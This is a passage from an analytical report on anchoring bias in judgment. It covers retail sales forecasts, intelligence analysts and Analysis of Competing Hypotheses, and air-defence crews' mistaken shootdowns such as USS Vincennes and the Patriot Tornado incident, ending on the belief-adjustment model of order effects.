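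The software's accuracy also matters. At the retailer, repeating last week's sales gave smaller average errors than either the software or the planners. For the forecasts that planners lowered, the average error was 24.5 percent with last week's sales, 28.5 percent with the planners' figure and 40.9 percent with the software's. Staying close to the software would have been a mistake there, even though raising its forecasts increased the error.

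None of the four companies' records show what the planners would have forecast without seeing the software's figure. To measure the figure's influence, a company could show some planners the software's real forecast and others a version raised or lowered by 10 percent, while giving both groups the same sales history and promotion news. The difference between the groups' final forecasts could be used to calculate an anchoring index. Comparing their errors would show whether the planners moved too far from the software's figure or not far enough.

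## Intelligence analysts: first assessments and structured techniques

A planner who changes the software's forecast soon learns from sales figures whether she was right, but an intelligence analyst may wait years to learn whether another government was building a weapon, and sometimes she never finds out. In the meantime she has to write an assessment, often from a few doubtful reports, and it becomes the starting point for the next one. The standard account of this problem is Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986.

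### How a first assessment hardens

Sometimes the anchor is a number. In the chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, Heuer notes that analysts who take over a subject have to update their predecessors' estimates, which may act as anchors. An inherited estimate is an informative anchor, since the predecessor presumably had reasons for it, but the new analyst may not know how much of it came from evidence and how much from an older estimate.

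More often an analyst's first assessment is an explanation, so the danger is diagnostic anchoring. Heuer draws on a 1964 experiment by Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter, who projected blurred pictures of ordinary things, such as a fire hydrant or a dog on grass, and slowly brought them into focus. The blurrier the picture was at the start, and the longer people looked at it in that state, the clearer it had to become before they recognized it. Heuer thinks people made an early guess and fitted the later versions into it. Analysts usually begin work on a problem when the evidence is least clear, so they may judge it less well than someone who first sees it later. This could be why a newcomer sometimes notices what colleagues have missed for ten years. However, recognizing a hydrant is very different from assessing a foreign government, and Heuer presents the comparison as conditional.

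Two features of the job probably make the problem worse. Reports arrive a few at a time, and each may be too weak on its own to overturn an existing view. When the American intelligence agencies later reviewed their work leading up to the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, they found that analysts had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's instead of examining all the evidence together. Readers also want an explanation within two or three days of an event, and once an analyst has put one in writing, she and her organization have an interest in defending it.

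### The assumption about Iraqi weapons

In March 2005, a presidential commission chaired by Judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb reported on American intelligence agencies' judgments about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. According to the Arms Control Association, it found the agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of those judgments. In conclusions reproduced by the website OnTheIssues, the commission said that analysts required proof that Iraq did not have the weapons and did not question their underlying hypotheses. Silberman told PBS that it had been reasonable to suspect Iraq, but that this assumption became "a hard conviction" with very little evidence to support it.

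Requiring proof of absence is a mistake even if the starting assumption is sensible. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that a country has hidden weapons, and that an inspection would miss them four times out of five. One inspection that finds nothing should lower her confidence only to about 88 percent. After ten such inspections, if their chances of success are independent, it should be

0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ / (0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 0.49.

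An analyst who considers each inspection separately, and notes that finding nothing is consistent with good hiding, could stay at 90 percent throughout. (If one clever hiding place defeats every inspection, the failures aren't independent and her confidence should fall less.)

The Iraq case can't show how much of the error came from anchoring. Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) argues that the public still could not tell whether White House pressure had caused it. Pressure and anchoring could have produced the same written assessments, so separating them requires an experiment on a question with no political stakes.

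### Army analysts and the enemy's route

Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, gave Army intelligence analysts a realistic battlefield scenario. As Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) describe the design in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, the analysts worked in pairs to choose which of three routes the enemy would most likely attack along, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received three rounds of 15 reports. In each round, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral.

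The analysts' confidence was generally high and tended to rise, whichever route they had chosen first. A small rise could be reasonable, because reports that favour two of the routes count against the third. An analyst who gave the routes 60, 30 and 10 percent would move to 67 and 33 percent for the first two if the reports ruled out the third and supported the other two equally.

The way the analysts weighed the evidence is harder to defend. After the last round, they rated how far each of the 45 reports supported or contradicted their preferred route, on a scale from −2 to +2. They gave supporting reports significantly more weight. They usually recognized that a contradictory report counted against their view, but they often treated such reports as neutral and sometimes as deliberate deception. Deception was possible, since armies do stage feints, but the enemy could just as easily have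 planted the reports that the analysts believed.

Cheikes and colleagues use "anchoring effect" for the failure to revise the first choice and "confirmation bias" for the unequal weighting of reports. The two are hard to distinguish in this experiment, because analysts can keep a first choice by giving little weight to reports that contradict it. A researcher could test the effect of choosing early by comparing these analysts with others who read all 45 reports before naming a route.

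### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Heuer thinks that most analysts pick the answer that seems most likely, check whether the evidence supports it and stop if it does. This method is weak because most of the evidence would usually support other answers too. He therefore devised Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), now one of the common structured analytic techniques, the written procedures that intelligence agencies use to discipline analysts' reasoning.

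Suppose an analyst's first view is that the enemy will attack along a northern road. She has two rival hypotheses and four items of evidence, and she marks each item as consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with each hypothesis:

| Evidence | Northern road | River valley | Southern hills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks are refuelling at a depot that serves all three routes | C | C | C |
| Radio traffic is heavy near the northern road | C | I | I |
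| Bridging equipment is moving toward the river | I | C | I |
| No artillery has moved within range of the northern road | I | C | C |

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the chapter that sets out the method, Heuer gives eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments, including assumptions and things that ought to be visible but aren't, like the missing artillery.
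3. Fill in the matrix one row at a time, asking how each item fits every hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and remove items that don't help to choose between them. The refuelling tanks go, because they fit every route.
5. Read down the columns and try to disprove each hypothesis. The valley has one I and the other routes have two each, so the valley is provisionally the likeliest.
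6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items. If the bridging equipment is a decoy, each route has one I and the valley loses its lead.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and not just the leading one.
8. Say which future events would change the conclusion, such as artillery moving north.

The tanks and the radio traffic both fit the northern road, so an analyst looking for support might have stopped there. The matrix weakens her first view because she must ask whether the same items fit the other routes and give more weight to evidence against a hypothesis than to evidence for it. She also has to spend time on hypotheses she would otherwise have neglected.

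An analyst can still bring her first view back into Heuer's matrix. Heuer says that if she disagrees with the result, she must have left out something that influences her and should add it. This keeps the matrix from replacing her judgment, but an analyst attached to her first view can keep adding considerations until it comes out ahead. Heuer's own example is about whether Iraq would retaliate for the American bombing of its intelligence headquarters in 1993. The strongest item against the hypothesis that Iraq would do nothing is an assumption, not a report.

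His advice about deception has a similar weakness. He warns analysts not to reject the possibility of deception just because they see no evidence of it, since a well-planned deception wouldn't leave any. That is a sensible reason to keep deception on the list of hypotheses. But an analyst who attributes all missing evidence to concealment can't disprove the hypothesis, which is close to what the commission criticized in the Iraq case.

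Counting the I's, which mark evidence as inconsistent with a hypothesis, is also crude because it treats a slight inconsistency the same as one that nearly rules out a hypothesis. Heuer accepts that the count gives only a rough ranking. He suggests that analysts can instead estimate how probable each item of evidence would be if each hypothesis were true.

### Whether it changes how people weigh evidence

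Before 2004, only one experiment, by Folker in 1999, had tested whether analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) works. Cheikes and colleagues report that ACH helped intelligence analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to another. They then ran their own experiment, which appeared in a journal as Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008). Its 24 participants worked for a large research company, and 12 had experience in intelligence analysis, with a median of 9.5 years.

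The participants judged what had caused the explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa in April 1989. The three hypotheses were that a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, that friction had caused a spark, and that another crewman had planted a device. They read 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15, and after each round they divided 100 points among the hypotheses. The researchers arranged the evidence so that the first two rounds favoured the ramming and planted-device hypotheses, while later rounds contained more evidence against both. The final ratio of supporting to contradicting evidence, as rated by the researchers, was 5.5 for friction and about 2.5 for each of the others.

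Half of the participants got a tutorial on analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and filled in a matrix as they read the evidence. The other half filled in a matrix only after reading. Participants gave more weight to evidence that confirmed what they believed when they received it, but their beliefs did not affect whether they took an item to support or contradict a hypothesis. The Army analysts had also usually recognized contradictory evidence. If bias mainly affects how much weight people give an item, marking it consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) corrects a mistake they seldom make. Analysts also have to judge how strong each item is, as the participants did here on a scale from −2 to +2.

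ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only among participants without experience as analysts. This is discouraging, since the technique is meant for analysts. But the study had only twelve experienced participants, about six in each of two conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also can't show whether ACH makes people more accurate, because nobody has established what caused the explosion.

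### Accuracy, coherence and order

*Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared two groups of analysts from the same cohort on a probability task. One group had recently been trained in ACH and used it, while the other had no such training and wasn't asked to use it. The ACH group was better at judging how useful each piece of information was, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate, so a procedure can improve one step of a judgment without improving the answer.

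The group without ACH also gave slightly more coherent probabilities. Probabilities of 60, 40 and 30 percent for three mutually exclusive explanations, for example, are incoherent because they add up to 130 percent. Both groups were also prone to unpacking effects, giving a possibility more total probability when it was divided into parts. ACH doesn't correct such errors, because it ranks hypotheses without requiring their probabilities to add up to 100 percent.

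Mandel and colleagues then tried correcting the answers by arithmetic. They first adjusted each analyst's probabilities to make them coherent, which they call coherentizing. In the example, the smallest adjustment is to take 10 points off each figure, which gives 50, 30 and 20. They then averaged the adjusted figures across analysts. Together the two steps reduced the average error by 61 percent, which would cut an error of 20 percentage points to about 8.

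This is a much larger gain than anyone has shown for ACH, but the method may not help against a shared anchor. Averaging works because different people's errors partly cancel. If ten analysts read the same first assessment and each moves 10 points too far toward it, their average will also be 10 points off, and making their figures add up to 100 won't necessarily correct this. To use averaging against anchoring, an agency would need some analysts to make their estimates before seeing the existing one.

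Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) studied 50 analysts and found that those trained in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and the researchers thought it might even add error. Even if ACH would work better when followed in full, trained analysts who skip steps in an experiment will probably skip them under a deadline too.

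Martha Whitesmith (2019) tested ACH on an intelligence scenario and found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor order effects. She notes that many published experiments on these biases had fewer than 50 participants, and argues that this doesn't by itself mean they lacked statistical power. That is true when an effect is large, but a small experiment that finds no benefit doesn't rule out a modest one.

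In 2020 Whitesmith combined earlier experiments on order effects in a meta-analysis, which she reports in *Predicting Serial Position Effects*. She found no compelling reason to think that order effects or confirmation bias work differently in intelligence analysis than elsewhere. This makes it more reasonable to apply results from other professions to analysts. She also found that order effects probably depend on how much information people receive, what type it is, whether they have to rely on memory and whether they are accountable for their answers. Some of these conditions are easier for an agency to change than its analysts' habits of thought. (Psychologists also have a formal model of when early or late evidence has more influence, which researchers have tested on air-defence officers.)

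Most of these experiments tested ACH as a package of training, matrix and instructions, so they can't show which part helps or harms. Dhami, Belton and colleagues began to study the parts separately in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (2024), which examined how ACH arranges information.

### The case for transparency

Supporters can reply that structured techniques have purposes besides accuracy. Heuer recommends ACH especially for controversial issues, where analysts may want an "audit trail" of what they considered and how they reached their judgment. He doesn't think anyone can avoid preconceptions, so for him objectivity means making assumptions explicit enough for others to challenge. In the matrix for the enemy's route, a colleague could see much more easily than in a page of prose that the conclusion depends on the bridging equipment,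 and could ask how good the report of it was.

The experiments were also quite unlike the setting Heuer had in mind. In the USS Iowa study, participants worked alone by email for up to two hours, and the researchers supplied the hypotheses. The study therefore left out the first step of ACH, in which a group tries to think of every explanation. That step may be the most useful against anchoring, because an analyst can't give proper weight to a hypothesis that hasn't occurred to her.

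These are good reasons not to dismiss ACH, but researchers could also test them. They could give reviewers the same flawed analysis either as a matrix or as ordinary prose, and count how many found the flaw. The matrix might do worse, since a neat table can make a biased judgment look more rigorous than it is. Such tests seem to fit the aims of the handbook of structured techniques. According to its introduction, reproduced in Sheen's *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), the book outlines procedures for evaluating and validating the techniques.

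### The Sirius games

Another approach is to train analysts rather than structure their analysis. Heuer doubted that awareness of anchoring was enough to prevent it. Apart from formal statistics, the only remedy he could suggest was to ignore earlier judgments and start again, and he admitted that no experimental evidence showed that this would work. IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, funded the Sirius programme, which used computer games that gave players practice and feedback as well as raising their awareness.

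In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported two experiments in which people had a single session of either playing a game or watching an instructional video. The second experiment covered anchoring and two other biases: judging probability by resemblance, and assuming that other people think as one does. In its game, "Missing: The Final Secret", players investigated a criminal charge against their employer. After each level, they learned how strongly they had shown each bias and received practice and advice on avoiding it.

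In the second experiment, according to rounded figures on the blog Isegoria, the game reduced the three biases by about 32 percent immediately and 24 percent at least two months later. The video reduced them by about 25 percent immediately and 19 percent later. Both lost about a quarter of their effect.

These figures combine three biases, so the lasting reduction in anchoring alone could have been larger or smaller. If the reduction applied equally to all three, an anchoring index of 0.36, like the one for the wheel of fortune, would fall to about 0.24 after the game and rise to about 0.27 two months later. *Training Anchoring and Representativeness Bias Mitigation Through a Digital Game* reports that a different game and an ordinary slideshow were both effective, so the game format may not be essential.

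Nobody seems to have shown that training against anchoring improves real intelligence assessments. The nearest evidence is *Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field* (2019), in which a game targeting confirmation bias rather than anchoring improved business students' decisions outside the laboratory. The paper acknowledges a concern that training could interfere with generally useful rules of thumb.

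A serious concern about training analysts to resist anchoring is that they might learn to distrust any number they are shown. That would help with a number from a wheel of fortune but not with a predecessor's careful estimate. Researchers could test trained analysts with anchors of known accuracy and check whether they still gave the good ones enough weight. An Army experiment on a related kind of training gives some reassurance. In *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, Cohen, Freeman and colleagues taught officers to think critically about their assessments, and found that the training neither lowered their confidence in their evaluations nor made them oversensitive to new information.

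## Air-defence crews: first track labels and mistaken shootdowns

An air-defence crew may have only minutes to reconsider a first assessment, while an intelligence analyst can often take days. The crew's first assessment is usually a label, such as "friend" or "assumed enemy", that a person or a computer attaches to a track, which is an object that radar or other sensors are following. If the label is wrong and nobody corrects it, the crew may shoot down an airliner or one of its own side's aircraft.

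The best-documented case is the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, with about 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team analysed the ship's data tapes and questioned the crew. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and senior officers' comments on them, so readers can compare what the ship's sensors recorded with what the crew believed.

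### How a track gets its label

Radar shows where an object is and how it is moving, but not what it is. Crews infer the rest from a handful of clues, and in the Gulf in 1988 none of them was reliable:

- A transponder is a device on an aircraft that answers a radio query with a code. Only military aircraft use the setting called Mode II, but airliners and military aircraft both use Mode III, and an attacker can simply switch the device off.
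- The place of origin helps if an airfield has only one kind of user. Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, which served both airliners and Iranian fighters.
- Speed separated the two poorly. Iranian F-14 fighters patrolled at 350 to 400 knots, and an Airbus like Flight 655 normally climbed at 350 to 370.
- Altitude was more useful, since a warship was unlikely to worry about anything above 25,000 feet. But Flight 655 was making a short trip to Dubai and was climbing only to 14,000.
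- Airliners kept to fixed corridors, but these covered at least half of the Gulf, and military aircraft flew along them too.

Under a standing order, American ships labelled every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". This was a defensible precaution, because an Iraqi aircraft had hit USS Stark by mistake the year before. But the label was not evidence of what an aircraft was, and the word "enemy" can lead a crew to mistake the precaution for an identification.

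On the Vincennes, the crew passed the label along mostly by voice. An operator who read a transponder code announced it on an internal circuit. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, repeated such reports on the same circuit, and another sailor attached the label to the track on the large screens. Captain Will Rogers relied on an air-warfare adviser who sat beside him, gathered these reports and recommended what to do. The adviser also reported by radio to the task force commander.

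The large screens showed a track's label, course and speed but could not show its altitude, which operators had to read from small displays on their consoles. The captain could therefore see the label more easily than the evidence against it. The task force commander, who had no usable live data from the ship, agreed that Rogers could fire if warnings failed, partly because the Vincennes had told him the aircraft was an F-14. His agreement looked like a second opinion but added almost no independent information, just as an auditor's expectation adds little when it starts from the client's own figure.

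### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

When Flight 655 took off, the Vincennes was firing on Iranian gunboats. This is what the tapes show and what the crew did, with times in Greenwich time and distances in nautical miles:

| Time | Ship's recorded data | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 feet; transponder in Mode III | An operator labels the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
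| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | A petty officer checks the airline schedule |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | First radio warnings |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet; still only Mode III | The same petty officer reports a Mode II code and a possible F-14; the F-14 label goes on the large screen |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The adviser tells the task force commander that the ship will fire at 20 miles; another officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
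| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire; warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, the coordinator begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | Just under 12 miles, above 12,000 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The schedule check could have shown that the track was an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the sailor found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was 27 minutes late.

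The F-14 label probably came from a fault in how the equipment worked. The petty officer had selected the airliner's track just after take-off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The selection followed the aircraft, but the area from which his separate transponder display accepted replies stayed over Bandar Abbas until he moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft parked at the airfield could have answered the ship's query with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Nobody traced the signal to a particular aircraft, but Fogarty's reconstruction explains why the code appeared only once. Some of the crew also thought the ship's signals-intelligence room had reported an F-14, but its operator denied this.

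Once the crew had the label, they used it in their warnings. On the military distress frequency they addressed an "Iranian fighter" and then an "Iranian F-14". The airliner's pilot could not hear these calls, and would not have recognized himself in them even if he had heard them. On the civilian frequency the crew called an "unidentified aircraft". Rogers took the silence as a sign of hostility. But the briefing for ships arriving in the Gulf had said that neither Iranians nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military frequency, so silence there could not distinguish between them. Silence on the civilian frequency was slightly stronger evidence of hostility, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to be listening.

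### The descent that did not happen

The reported descent is the error most likely to have been caused by the label. The coordinator said that he called out the range and a falling altitude at every mile from 11 miles inward, but his own console would have shown a steady climb. If he believed the aircraft was an attacking F-14, he could have seen or heard what he expected from an attack. Fogarty considered two simpler explanations possible. The coordinator might have read out only the range, which others took for altitude, or he might have confused the two numbers on his display.

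The reported rate of descent fits a mix-up of this kind. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, said the reports described a fall of 1,000 feet per mile. An aircraft closing from 11 miles to 10 to 9 would appear to descend at that rate if someone misread its range in miles as its altitude in thousands of feet.

Confusion over track numbers may also have contributed, though the evidence is weaker. The Vincennes first called the airliner track 4474, then adopted the number 4131 that another American ship had given it. Three minutes later a British ship used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. At about 06:52 one operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds, when the friendly aircraft's speed was 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, though it never exceeded about 385 before the missiles hit. Fogarty ruled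 out a mix-up because no two tracks had shared the number 4131, but someone could still have looked up the airliner's old number. The similar speeds could also be a coincidence.

The crew's memories make the events harder to judge. Several of them recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet around the time of firing, but the airliner was at that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea. They had probably seen a real number and misremembered when they saw it. The ship's list of recorded circuits doesn't include the internal circuit that carried the coordinator's reports, so even the timing of the reported descent rests mainly on testimony.

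### What Aegis had recorded

A sailor entered the first label under the standing order, and a sailor also supplied the F-14 label. The investigation doesn't support the claim, made in some recent papers on automation, that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had identified an airliner and that the crew overruled it. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking.

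The claim is partly true. Aegis correctly recorded the Mode III code and the climb, and Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Rogers had relied on that data alone. But a fighter could also transmit a Mode III code, and the screens didn't identify the aircraft as an airliner. The crew misread or neglected accurate data, but this wasn't algorithm aversion, because Aegis gave them no identification to reject.

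### "Scenario fulfillment"

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the crew's accounts differed so much from the tapes. Drawing on their analysis, he concluded that the coordinator had distorted information "in an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". The investigation's term for this is "scenario fulfillment".

The idea overlaps with diagnostic anchoring, but a scenario can exist before anyone sees the track. The crew knew that F-14s had moved to Bandar Abbas the week before, that Iranian fighters had flown during a naval battle in April, and that intelligence had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. An Iranian patrol plane to the west was also flying as if to guide an attacker. The crew would have had these reasons to expect an attack even if they had never heard the F-14 label.

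Expecting a hostile aircraft was partly reasonable too, because a track approaching from Iran during a gun battle was more likely to be hostile than the same track on a quiet morning. The mistake would have been to count that expectation twice, first to accept a doubtful F-14 report and then to interpret the aircraft's silence and position as confirmation. Rogers, for example, thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre of its corridor. The corridor was 20 miles wide, but the ship's screen showed it as a single line.

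Time pressure explains much of what the crew failed to check. Rogers learned of the possible threat less than four minutes before he decided to fire, and reports that the aircraft was descending began only 20 to 30 seconds before that decision. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim the other had thrown books and equipment around the room. In the last minute or so, the officer coordinating the air engagement pressed the wrong buttons five times while trying to select a missile. Crew members who were struggling to operate their consoles were unlikely to question the identification.

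An officer stood up and told Rogers that the track might be an airliner. Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement, but nobody seems to have pursued the warning. The adviser had the altitude on a display in front of him but didn't look. He said he trusted the people reporting to him. This could be anchoring on the F-14 label, but it could equally be ordinary delegation, since a captain and his adviser can't check every number themselves. Fogarty recommended that the adviser no longer double as the ship's radio talker.

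There is also some evidence that the label had not fixed Rogers's mind. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but held off. Crist says this was because the ship had detected no radar signals from an F-14. So Rogers gave weight to evidence that didn't fit the label, though not enough to change his decision to fire.

The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe argued that without the F-14 report the track would have stayed "assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. If Crowe is right, the decisive label was the one the track got under the standing order, and it mainly governed what the crew did, whatever they believed. Crist ordered a correction to the guidance under which all tracks from Iran started as assumed enemies.

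### The view from USS Sides

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, tracked the same aircraft. Two of her sailors judged it to be a "Haj" flight, the crews' nickname for the regular airliner from Bandar Abbas across the Gulf. They thought they had told the officer directing the Sides's weapons, but he didn't remember hearing it. The Vincennes had announced an F-14 over the radio, but the Sides's captain, David Carlson, judged the aircraft no threat. He saw it at 11,000 feet and based his judgment on its path relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar signals and what he had seen before.

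The Sides is an imperfect control group for the effect of accepting the label, because the aircraft wasn't heading for her and she wasn't in a gunfight. Her officers may also have been unusually ready to doubt the Vincennes. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* describes an earlier encounter with an Iranian frigate in which Robert Hattan, Carlson's predecessor, thought the Vincennes was too close and disliked how the situation was developing. The comparison shows that the available evidence allowed a different judgment, but it doesn't explain why the Vincennes's crew didn't reach it.

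### The Patriot's own label

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. Patriot is an American ground-based missile system whose software classifies tracks and can recommend an engagement or carry one out. The software gave the Tornado the wrong first label. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* attributes the shootdown to mistaking the Tornado for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

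The computer's criteria for such missiles covered the many types in use worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it started its descent. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq, according to the copy of its findings in *Gulf Tornado BOI Published*, an aviation forum discussion.

An invented example shows why broad criteria matter. Suppose that 1,000 friendly aircraft fly past a battery for every real anti-radiation missile, and that the computer flags all of the missiles but also 1 in 200 of the aircraft. It will then flag five aircraft for each missile, so a flagged track has a one-in-six chance of being a missile:

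1 / (1 + 1,000 × 0.005) = 1/6.

The classification is an informative anchor, since it raises the probability from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 6. A crew that treats it as nearly certain is far too confident. But an operator who sees only the label can't know this unless someone has told her how often the computer is wrong.

The crew also had some apparent confirmation, because the Tornado didn't answer the battery's transponder query. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who announced the findings to Parliament, listed the failure of the aircraft's transponder among the contributory factors. He said the immediate cause was that the battery's crew misidentified the aircraft while following their self-defence rules. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists eight contributory factors, including those rules of engagement, the crew's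 training, the routing of aircraft and the battery operating on its own.

Automation bias is a doubtful explanation, because the crew may have had little evidence that the computer was wrong. Equipment error produced both the false label and the silence that seemed to confirm it, and the rules allowed the crew to fire on that basis. Expectation probably mattered less than on the Vincennes, because the software chose the category. Anchoring would have contributed only if the crew had other information, such as the Tornado's route home, and gave it less weight because of the label.

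In early April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, examined both shootdowns and a third incident. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* says that in the third incident a Patriot system wrongly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot then bombed a radar. Without using the Patriot's software, he too had apparently mistaken a friendly system for a hostile one.

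SpaceNews reported from the board's unclassified summary that the batteries had too much autonomy and that their crews should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The summary also criticized poorly performing identification systems and the failure to combine data from the Patriot radar with data from other sensors. That last failure matters for anchoring because a crew can't correct a label with information it never receives. Giving people a larger role would help only if they also had better information, since on the Vincennes people made the identification and got it wrong.

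The board called the problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled by the lack of a lasting fix, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews after the war, blamed the crews' uncritical trust in the automation, and training that taught them to follow drills more than to question the computer. If he is right, the remedy is partly to teach operators when the classification is likely to fail. Telling them to be generally sceptical could lead them to ignore a real missile, and the Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News.

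### Tehran and the Red Sea

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier and expected retaliation. Iran's investigators reported in 2021 that the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign it, so its bearings were off by about 105 degrees and the departing airliner seemed to be approaching the city. The operator tried to reach his command centre, got no answer and fired without permission.

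If this account is accurate, the false bearing, the expected attack and the failed call are enough to explain the decision, with little role for anchoring. But the investigators worked for the state that had shot the aircraft down, and Canadian officials criticized their report for giving too little evidence.

The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, found that the Gettysburg had mistaken returning fighters for anti-ship missiles. It cited too little joint training with the carrier group, a lack of cohesion within the group and the failure of people on the cruiser to forcefully challenge the decision. The group had been defending itself against missiles and drones from Yemen, so the crew had good reason to expect more, and little time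 to decide. The reluctance to challenge could reflect anchoring on the missile label, but people also keep quiet because they defer to a captain or assume he knows something they don't.

### Why an inquiry can't prove anchoring

Anchoring is the difference between the judgment a crew made after seeing a label and the one it would have made without it, and an inquiry can establish only the first. On the Vincennes, the F-14 label came during a gunfight, along with an intelligence warning and an aircraft that didn't answer radio calls, and all of these pushed the crew toward the same decision. Fogarty could show that the label was wrong and that people repeated it, but he couldn't determine what the crew would have done in those seven minutes without it.

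Inquiries also study only the cases that went wrong. Under the standing order, crews should have first labelled every airliner leaving Bandar Abbas an assumed enemy, and ten were scheduled for 3 July alone. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft, only two of them commercial. Most airliners evidently passed unchallenged, so crews must have regularly set aside the first label. Nobody investigated those cases, so it is impossible to say how often a wrong label persists or what usually corrects it.

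Investigators also know the outcome, which can make a mistaken belief look more stubborn than it may have been. The psychiatrist and physiologist in the Vincennes case arrived after the formal hearing had closed, and Fogarty asked them to explain discrepancies he had already found. Their explanation, scenario fulfillment, is plausible, but almost any misreport that matched the crew's belief could count as an example of it. A better test would be whether all the crew's errors fit the label. Some errors were unrelated to it. For example, several people remembered the wrong transponder code but still a civilian one, which suggests that stress and poor memory also contributed.

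To isolate the label's effect, researchers would have to show similar crews the same simulated track, randomly label it "assumed enemy" or "unknown" at first, and keep the warnings, workload and later evidence identical. Experiments that varied the order in which Patriot and Navy officers received evidence have come closer to this than any inquiry into a shootdown could.

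## Experiments with air-defence officers on the order of evidence

Researchers changed the order of the evidence they gave Patriot officers to test a model that the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). The model is a version of anchoring and adjustment, but it often predicts that the last piece of evidence will have the most influence.

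### The belief-adjustment model

Suppose an officer receives evidence one item at a time. On this model, she starts from her current belief, adjusts it for the new item, and uses the result as the anchor for the next one:

*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ[*s*(*x*ₖ) − *R*]

- *S*ₖ is how strongly she believes the hypothesis, from 0 to 1, after *k* items. *S*ₖ₋₁ is her belief just before the latest item.
- *x*ₖ is the latest item, and *s*(*x*ₖ) is her own rating of it.
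- *R* is the reference point she compares the rating with.
- *w*ₖ is the weight she gives the adjustment, from 0 to 1.

The reference point, *R*, depends on how she thinks about the evidence. If she asks whether an item counts for or against the hypothesis, *R* is 0 and her ratings run from −1 to +1. If she treats each item as an estimate of the answer, *R* is her current belief, so a rating of 0.6 raises a belief of 0.5 but lowers one of 0.8. The examples below use the first version, which fits the question of whether an aircraft is hostile.

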